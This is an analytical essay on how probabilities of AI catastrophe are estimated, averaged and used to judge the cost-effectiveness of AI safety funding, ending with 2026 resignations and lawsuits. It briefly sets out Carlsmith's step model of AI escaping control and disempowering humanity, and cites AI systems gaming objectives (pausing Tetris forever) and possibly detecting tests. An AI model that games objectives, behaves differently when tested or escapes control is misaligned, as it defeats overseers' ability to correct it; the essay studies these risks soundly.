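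*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a way to decide without probabilities, in which people propose options, criticize them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. This is a sensible way to eliminate bad plans. But if the remaining choice is whether to pay for a precaution, the critics still have to judge whether the danger is likely enough to justify the expense.

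Unreliable estimates are also not evidence of safety. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander criticizes people who reason that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that no one can foresee the effects of such a radical technology and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what to expect, and few people would find that reassuring. He also shows that it is easy to find past cases to support either side. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, but he says that a more intelligent human species has arisen about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time.

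Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, a probability of 50%, has a weakness too. It assumes the person divides the future into two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. With the five outcomes in Grace's question about long-run impact, the same reasoning would give 20% for the worst one. Alexander himself rejects this sort of counting when he considers whether Cowen might be treating extinction as one of a hundred equally likely scenarios. But he adds that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, so the rule hardly matters in practice.

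Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the simple form of the fallacy. They want governments to choose policies compatible with a range of estimates that do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if the forecasts are so unreliable, and whether governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high.

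Giving estimates as numbers also exposes disagreements that words would hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, use the episode to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed the difference. Alexander makes a similar point about landing on Mars by 2050. An engineer could call both a 5% and a 25% chance "unlikely", but a space agency might plan quite differently for each.

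### Ranges of probability

A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Alexander gives heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin he suspects is biased, though he doesn't know which way. If each coin then lands heads five times in a row, the probability of heads stays at 50% for the fair coin. Someone who initially thought every degree of bias equally likely should now give the other coin a 6/7 chance of heads, or about 86%.

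Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, a person should hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one. For AI catastrophe, someone's set might range from 0.1% to 10%. They can still learn from researchers' reports by applying Bayes' theorem to every probability in the set. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 would shift the range to 0.3% to 25%, which is higher but proportionally almost as wide.

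It is harder to make a decision from a range of risk estimates than from a single estimate. Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the risk of catastrophe, whatever that risk is, but would mean giving up benefits worth 1% of everything the catastrophe would destroy. If the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, the expected benefit of the restriction is between 0.05% and 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy, which could be less or more than the 1% given up.

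Under a rule that decision theorists call maximality, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Neither the restriction nor doing nothing meets that standard, so a government may choose either. A more cautious rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of up to 10%, while the restriction has one of up to 6% (5% from the remaining risk plus the 1% cost), so under this rule the government should adopt the restriction. It could also use the midpoint of the range. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%, which favors the restriction, but the midpoint in terms of ratios is 1%, which doesn't.

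The worst-case rule favors the restriction only because the example assumes that the restriction works. If it might instead backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and raise the risk by a tenth, its worst expected loss would be 12%, and the same rule would favor doing nothing. Dependable precautions that cause little loss avoid most of these difficulties. One that halved the risk and caused a loss of 0.01% would be worthwhile at every probability in the range and under all of these rules.

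The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people whose probabilities are ranges can knowingly turn down a guaranteed gain. He imagines two bets, offered one after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But for someone whose probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, so maximality allows them to refuse both. A defender of ranges can answer that people should evaluate the bets as a pair, since the pair wins $5 at every probability. Elga replies that having refused the first bet should make no difference to whether they take the second. A government that judged precautions one at a time could also turn down a guaranteed gain.

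### Mean and median

Headlines about surveys usually give the median, but expected value depends on the mean. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI poses a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it poses a 30% risk. The median of these possibilities is 0.1%. Their overall probability of catastrophe is the mean,

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%,

and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they consider unlikely.

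A wide range has the same effect. If someone thinks the risk lies between 0.01% and 10%, and finds every order of magnitude in that range equally plausible, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.4%. Logarithmic scoring rewards them for reporting the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor include this in a footnote to their case that forecasts are inflated, because the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a person's true belief. The median may be better for describing someone's opinion, but the mean is the right number for choosing an action by expected value, and a forecaster who reports it isn't exaggerating.

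The value of safety work is proportional to the mean risk only if the work removes the same share of the risk in every case. In the example with risks of 0.1% and 30%, a project that halved the risk whichever figure was correct would lower the overall probability by about 1.5 percentage points. If it halved the small risk but not the large one, it would lower the overall probability by only 0.045 points.

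Averaging different people's answers also requires a judgment about how the answers relate to the truth. In Grace's survey, the median for the no-deadline question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A listener who believed that one respondent was right but had no idea which should adopt the mean, while a listener who suspected that the highest answers came mostly from carelessness should stay closer to the median. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds, which for two people is the square root of the product of their odds. If one person says 1% and the other says 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%. In some tests on ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has done better than both the mean and the median.

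### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average makes a large difference in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), an essay about how disagreement over the separate steps to a catastrophe affects its overall probability. Froolow, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people from websites where AI risk is a frequent topic. The questions followed philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, in which AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe only if six steps all occur. Respondents assumed that someone builds AGI and estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had occurred.

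| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

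Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% respondents gave when asked about the catastrophe directly. But Froolow argues that multiplying averages hides the effect of disagreement. A simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when average estimates imply there should be many. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in around 5%. The ordinary mean was about 9.6%, while Froolow's headline figure, the geometric mean of odds, was 1.6%.

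Low results are common because a single low answer can make the product very small, and no high answer can offset it. If each of the six steps has a probability of 60%, the result is 4.7%. Lowering one of them to 5% cuts the result to 0.4%, but raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%.

For a bet or a budget, though, 1.6% is too low. A 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% would alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. If the simulations represent ways the world might be, the overall probability is their ordinary mean, 9.6%. Froolow mildly prefers the geometric mean but cares more about the spread than about any average. Even 1.6% is not negligible to Froolow, who points out that someone who learned that donating bone marrow carried a 1.6% chance of death would have to think very hard about it.

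Even 9.6% may understate what the respondents believed, because the simulation mixed answers from different people. Suppose an optimist gives each of three steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.1% and 72.9%, with a mean of 36.5%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step lowers the mean to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. When Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds rose to 2.3%.

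The result also depends on a model in which a catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. One could instead list the steps that have to go right for humanity to survive. If there were three, each with a 60% chance, humanity's chance of survival would be 21.6%, and disagreement about each step would make survival very unlikely in many simulations.

Froolow's point about the spread doesn't depend on the 1.6%. If we knew the risk was close to 10%, further research into its size would be of little use. If it is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, finding out which could be very useful, because people might accept large economic losses to avoid the higher risk but not the lower one. Froolow recommends that this research start with the chance that humanity could stop an AI that had gained the means to do great damage. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally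 expert gave a 75.9% chance that such an AI would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57.0% for the whole sample.

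## Is safety work worth its cost if only people alive today count?

The high-probability argument justifies paying for safety work only if there is a fair chance of catastrophe and the work saves the lives of people alive today more cheaply than other accepted ways of saving lives. Surveys and forecasts mainly address the chance of catastrophe, and advocates have had to supply most of the other numbers themselves.

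### Wiblin's chain of estimates

In 2015 Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote out an example of this reasoning for critics who had called safety work a Pascal's mugging. He presented the numbers as what someone in the field might believe. This person thinks there is a 10% chance that people will create superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem. A team of five suitable people, starting now and continuing for their whole careers, would add 1% of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is then

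0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin checked the team's 1% against the size of the field. Adding five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%, which implies that about 25 people were already doing the work.

Of these numbers, only the 10% has much evidence behind it, and that evidence consists of opinions. It was a cautious choice even at the time, since the typical researcher in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century. The 30% is a guess, because there is no record of anyone succeeding or failing at making a superintelligence safe. The 1% is also a guess, but a fairly modest one given the size of the field, since it assumes that a fifth more effort would achieve a hundredth of the available success.

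The chain also stops short of lives saved. It gives the chance of making AI significantly more aligned, but superintelligence might turn out harmless without the team's help. If it would otherwise kill everyone with a probability of 10%, one member of the team saves

0.00006 × 0.10 × 8 billion = 48,000 lives in expectation.

More recent estimates would change the chain in both directions. The median LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, eight times Wiblin's figure, though AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence. Meanwhile the field has grown. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research* (2026) gives a rough count of 1,100 full-time researchers, so five more people would add less than half a percent to the effort. If equal percentage increases in effort have equal effects, the team now adds about 0.025% of the chance of success, where Wiblin's team added 1%. The new result is

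0.80 × 0.30 × 0.00025 = 0.00006, or 0.006%.

The whole team now accomplishes what Wiblin credited to one member, so each person saves about 9,600 lives in expectation. This is lower than his estimate because the growth of the field has outweighed the greater likelihood of powerful AI. The team may also have less time, since Wiblin's five had their whole careers, and people starting today will have perhaps a quarter of that if AGI arrives within ten years.

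### The cost of saving a life

For an estimate in dollars, one can turn to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, which they call highly conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They use it to argue from the value of future generations, but it works equally well for the present one:

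0.00001 × 8 billion = 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each.

The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for the programs that save the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,500 and malaria nets for about $5,500. Safety work at $12,500 per life would cost two to four times as much, so a donor who cared only about people alive today should buy supplements and nets.

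A rich government pays far more to save a life. Its economists look at how much people will spend, or give up in pay, to avoid small risks of death. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. That is more than 1,100 times the cost per life implied by Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound.

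Donors and governments therefore need very different reductions in risk to justify the spending. To match a charity that saves a life for $4,500, $1 billion of safety work has to lower the risk by about 1 in 36,000, nearly three times the lower bound. A government that valued every life in the world at $14.2 million would need a reduction of only 1 in 114 million. If the United States counted only its own population of about 330 million, it would need a reduction of 1 in 4.7 million.

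The baseline risk affects these results only through the difference made, as some combinations show:

| Baseline risk | Share of it that $1 billion removes | Difference made | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | 8 million | $125 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
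| 50% | 0.001% | 0.0005 points | 40,000 | $25,000 |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% but thinks the problem is nearly impossible to solve should spend less on safety work than someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks the problem is fairly easy to solve.

Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated that AI safety work costs $375 per life saved. He took a 10% risk from the philosopher Toby Ord and an estimate from 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%, and he assumed the spending would last 30 years. Greaves and MacAskill use the same 1%, but Lifland's total spending is three times theirs and his baseline risk is a hundred times higher, so their $12,500 per life becomes $375. Lifland was unsure whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point, and chose the former. The other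 reading would have given $37.50. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns about this ambiguity, because treating a relative reduction as an absolute one is equivalent to assuming a baseline risk of 100%.

At $375 per life, AI safety would save lives for less than GiveWell's charities, which Lifland put at $4,500. He still didn't think the comparison settled much, since either figure for existential risks could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He concluded that anyone who wants to give these risks strong priority over global health may have to care about future people.

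### Whose lives, and how many years

The $12,500 figure depends on every one of these catastrophes killing everyone alive today. But Greaves and MacAskill's definition includes takeovers in which many people survive under an AI's control. It also covers a century, and nearly everyone alive today will have died of other causes by its end.

The sooner a catastrophe happens, the more years of life people alive today would lose. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumes an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves the average person 32.5 years. In the simplest version of the calculation, extinction at a random time in the next century takes an average of 5.3 years from each person alive today, because it would often come after they had already died. Extinction at a random time in the next decade takes an average of 27.5 years.

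So the same total risk is about five times worse for the present generation if it all falls within ten years, which is why short deadlines like Hubinger's matter so much to the high-probability argument. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers a century, and if it is spread evenly, the cost of saving the equivalent of 32.5 years of life rises from $12,500 to about $77,000. GiveWell's programs also mostly save young children, who may have twice as many years left as the average person.

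Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and estimated that reducing it costs about $13,000 per year of life saved. He concluded that this compares badly with the best global health programs but well with what rich countries spend on extra healthcare.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the case to the American government in the terms it uses for road safety. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is

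1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in it in the next decade is about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total for the decade. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation allowed at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Economists discount later benefits, and at 7% a year for ten years the sum falls to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their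 share alone, $517 billion, is more than the cost.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States and all catastrophes with fewer than 5 billion deaths. With the original values, the precautions are worth their cost if they lower the risk by at least 0.06 points.

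At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley list goes to AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest goes to defenses against pandemics, including a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument because of the pandemic measures and still doubt that the AI spending does any good. Judged separately by the same method, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe on this scale by about 1 in 65,000 to be worth its cost. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for the effect of $1 billion implies a reduction more than six times as large, if $10 billion does ten times as much.

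Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and say the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. Their judgment about the package as a whole is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to support it.

Lifland objects that donors should compare safety work with the best thing they could do anywhere in the world, not with what the US government will pay to save an American. That is right for donors, but a government that turns down the precautions is unlikely to send the money to malaria programs abroad, and it already approves regulations that save lives at a far higher cost.

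Governments don't always apply the benchmark. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* reported that the Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a dollar value on lives saved by new rules on two air pollutants. The agency considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. An official who considers such estimates too uncertain for soot is unlikely to accept them for superintelligence.

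### A budget for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins with a rough comparison. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

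In the model, a typical person who cares nothing for future generations divides their income between consumption and safety. Part of the risk can't be removed at any price, and each further dollar removes less of the rest. If total spending comes to z years of GDP, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)ᶻ.

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones's main example sets the baseline risk at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, and assumes that any catastrophe would come at the end of ten years. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

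Because the true values are unknown, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a baseline risk of 0% to 2%. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in nearly all the others, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With baseline risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that a 1% risk is enough to justify economically large measures.

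The main example seems inconsistent with Jones's own value for a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft compares the effect of ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption. If the equation includes all ten years of costs, the optimal budget is zero at a 1% risk and stays at zero until the baseline risk reaches about 2.4%. It reaches 15.8% of GDP when the baseline risk is 10%. With this correction, Jones's largest budgets require a risk close to Hubinger's estimate, so people who think 1% is nearer the truth can't rely on them.

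The model also assumes that spending reduces risk very little. In the main example, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. That is about 0.000008 points per $1 billion, less than a hundredth of Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. If their bound is right, the first few billion dollars are easily worth spending by American standards, even with a baseline of 0.1%. A model of the whole economy can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and the result depends on that assumption more than on anything else in the calculation.

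*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a related model to estimate the most that society should be willing to pay to remove the risk of AI doom completely. The figure is similarly large, at least 10% of consumption every year, even when the probability of doom is around 1%. It is not a recommended budget for work that removes only part of the risk. The payments and benefits in the model also continue forever, well beyond the lives of people alive today.

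### Does the work lower the risk?

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They contrast it with NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, which had cost $71 million by 2012 and found over 90% of the nearby ones at least a kilometer wide. They estimate that the search lowered the risk of extinction by about 5 in a billion for every $1 billion spent. Counting only extinction and only people alive today, that is 40 lives saved per $1 billion, or $25 million per life. AI safety work looks 2,000 times cheaper, but that comparison depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

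Some critics think safety work achieves nothing, because researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists. But existing systems already show some of the problems that worry safety researchers. Shulman and Thornley mention a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that appeared to have learned to reach a coin at the right end of a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept heading right. Researchers can study such cases, but a remedy that works on them may fail on a system that can detect that it is being tested.

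The people best placed to judge whether safety research is working are mostly those doing it. Lifland says he somewhat discounts their more optimistic estimates, because believing in the work helps with motivation and people who think a problem is hopeless tend to leave. He also thinks the best projects are much more effective than the last one that gets funded, so an average for the field could lead a donor to overestimate or underestimate what a donation would achieve.

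Safety work could also make things worse. A technique that makes AI systems more obedient makes them easier to sell, and the profits may pay for faster development. Warnings about the power of AI may attract people who want that power. In a reply under his own post, Lifland wrote that it was unclear whether past efforts, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

A project's expected benefit falls quickly as the chance that it does harm rises. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth, of what it would be if success were certain, so a cost of $12,500 per life becomes $62,500. At even odds the expected benefit is zero, however high the baseline risk. Research into detecting deception seems less likely to backfire than a law that might drive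 AI development to less careful countries.

If AI would save lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths. In slides from a 2025 talk, Jones considers how large a one-time risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. People who value extra consumption highly would accept 33%. Those who value it less and less as they get richer would accept 2% or less, because they would rather live longer than consume more. But if AI also halved the death rate, even they would accept about 25%, since someone who cares only about staying alive has no reason to treat death from AI differently from death from cancer.

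About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, postponing it for a year would mean about 30 million more deaths, or 0.4% of the people now alive. For those people, a one-year pause would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it doesn't have to meet that threshold. People who value future generations would accept a much longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk, so leaving those generations out matters most when judging policies that slow AI down.

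### More money, smaller effects

When Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate, they described AI safety as extremely neglected. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the only major foundation that treated it as a key focus, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the foundation gave $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expects to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

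Additional money usually does less good as a field grows, because funders choose the most promising projects first. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that further donations would be 10 to 100 times less effective than the first billion dollars, which would make GiveWell's charities the better choice for anyone who counts only people alive today. Lifland expected logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk. Doubling a $1 billion budget takes about 33 times as much money as doubling a $30 million one, so each added dollar does about a thirtieth as much. If the estimate of $12,500 per life was right at $30 million, saving a life would cost about $400,000 at $1 billion. GiveWell's charities could save about 90 lives for that sum, but it is still less than 3% of the value the Department of Transportation puts on one American life.

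Much more money may be coming. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, which could yield $37 billion in donations a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model of where the money will go, puts AI safety's share at $6.84 billion a year, with much of the wealth becoming available in 2028. These sums depend heavily on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, and on donors keeping promises that may not be binding.

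### Now or later

A donor could also invest the money and give it to safety work in a few years. Greaves and MacAskill point out that waiting can be attractive when nobody knows how well current projects perform, as can paying for research into which projects work best. Researchers will know more by then and will be able to experiment on systems closer to the ones they fear.

Funding for safety work is expected to grow rapidly, which is a reason to give now rather than wait. Suppose a donor invests $1 million at 7% a year and has $1.4 million after five years. If the field's budget has quadrupled by then and returns are logarithmic, the larger sum does only about 35% of the good that $1 million would do today. Waiting would do more good only if better knowledge made each project roughly three times as effective. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving calls now a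 uniquely high-impact time for new donors, partly because its own main funder is not well placed to support some organizations.

Waiting is also riskier for those who expect catastrophe soon. Money that arrives in 2031 can't prevent a disaster in 2030, and may come too late to influence systems that companies have already designed. The LEAP panel forecasts that little of the century's danger falls in the next five years, so a donor who accepts its forecasts would lose little by waiting. But if Christiano's forecasts are right, a takeover could well come before the donor's investment matured.

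## What has been argued from these probabilities in public?

In 2016, ten years before Hubinger's post, Holden Karnofsky argued that Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then ran, should make spending on AI safety a priority because there was at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes his definition of transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The 10% was the chance that the technology would arrive, not that it would cause a disaster. Karnofsky's 20 years and Hubinger's decade both end in 2036, and Hubinger now gives extinction by then about the same minimum probability that Karnofsky gave the technology's arrival.

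The foundation later set up a team to examine the beliefs behind its priorities. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Karnofsky's 10% is about "AI soon," but the case for safety work depends at least as much on "AI bad."

### Dropping the philosophy

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that effective altruists stop introducing newcomers to the subject through moral philosophy. He argued that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes, people have enough reason to work on it, whatever they think about the distant future. He thought that newcomers would accept only so many strange ideas, and that claims about risk were easier to support objectively than claims about the moral importance of future people.

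Some readers accepted the 1% but disputed what followed from it. One replied that an important problem also needs a plan for making the 1% smaller, and that many people in the field doubt that most safety research does so. Another supposed that $100 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and counted seven generations of 8 billion people:

$100 billion / (7 × 8 billion × 0.001) ≈ $1,800 per life.

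This is similar to the cost of saving a life through a good malaria program. Others in the discussion thought $10 billion or less would be enough, which lowers the cost to $180. But most of those seven generations aren't born yet, so the calculation depends on the philosophy that Nanda wanted to leave out. If only people alive today count, the cost is $12,500 per life with the first assumption and $1,250 with the second, and neither calculation uses the 1%.

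In May 2023 more than 500 people signed the best-known public statement on AI risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could sign it, and so could Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%. This made it easy for people to agree, but signatories might want very different policies, such as more research grants or a ban.

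### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought these probabilities to a far larger audience, though he gave none himself. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as careful.

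Coxon asked other researchers to think about what the next few years would be like and to "call for different conditions". A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized him for not specifying those conditions. Other critics suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested.

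Nolan describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% that the typical respondent in Grace's 2022 survey gave for losing control of AI, but the survey question had no deadline.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said he believes the company "is trying its best", but gave no reason for staying. An essay he wrote a year earlier, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), may partly explain his decision. In it, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" and thought he would probably choose the values that one of them, Claude 3 Opus, would reach on reflection over those of a median human. Someone who thinks alignment methods have worked fairly well so far has a reason to help extend them to more powerful systems.

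Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, shared his fears and left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explains that he is joining METR because he doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while outsiders can't see what happens inside them. He wants companies to report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards and let independent assessors check that they do. He writes that merely holding AI progress to its present pace could be "a win". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

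Yoshua Bengio went further on October 8, asking everyone who puts safety first to leave the leading companies. In his open letter, Bengio (2026) grants that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that the United States must win the race against China, or one company against another, because he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that remains under human control, so he has an interest in the matter. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

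In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew of a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of its size, because the leaders have mostly not shown how they arrived at their probabilities.

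### Executives who warn and keep building

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the lawsuit, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Many people find it absurd that someone who believes this runs an AI company. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The cases differ because passengers can get off a plane and grounding it removes the danger, whereas other companies would go on building AI if Anthropic closed.

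To decide whether to close Anthropic, Amodei would have to compare the risk of extinction with the company in the race to the risk without it. Suppose the risk with it is 25%. If its rivals would be more careless without its research and example, the risk without it might be 26%, and Anthropic would be saving 80 million lives in expectation. If it mainly makes its rivals hurry, the risk without it might be 24%, and Anthropic would be causing 80 million deaths in expectation. Amodei could give the same 25% estimate in either case. Hubinger and Bengio could agree exactly about the danger and still disagree about whether a safety researcher does more good inside a company or outside it.

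Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10%. Even that figure assumes the company could keep its researchers and computers idle, but the researchers would more likely move to competitors. If superintelligence were otherwise five years away, a 10% slowdown would delay it by about half a year.

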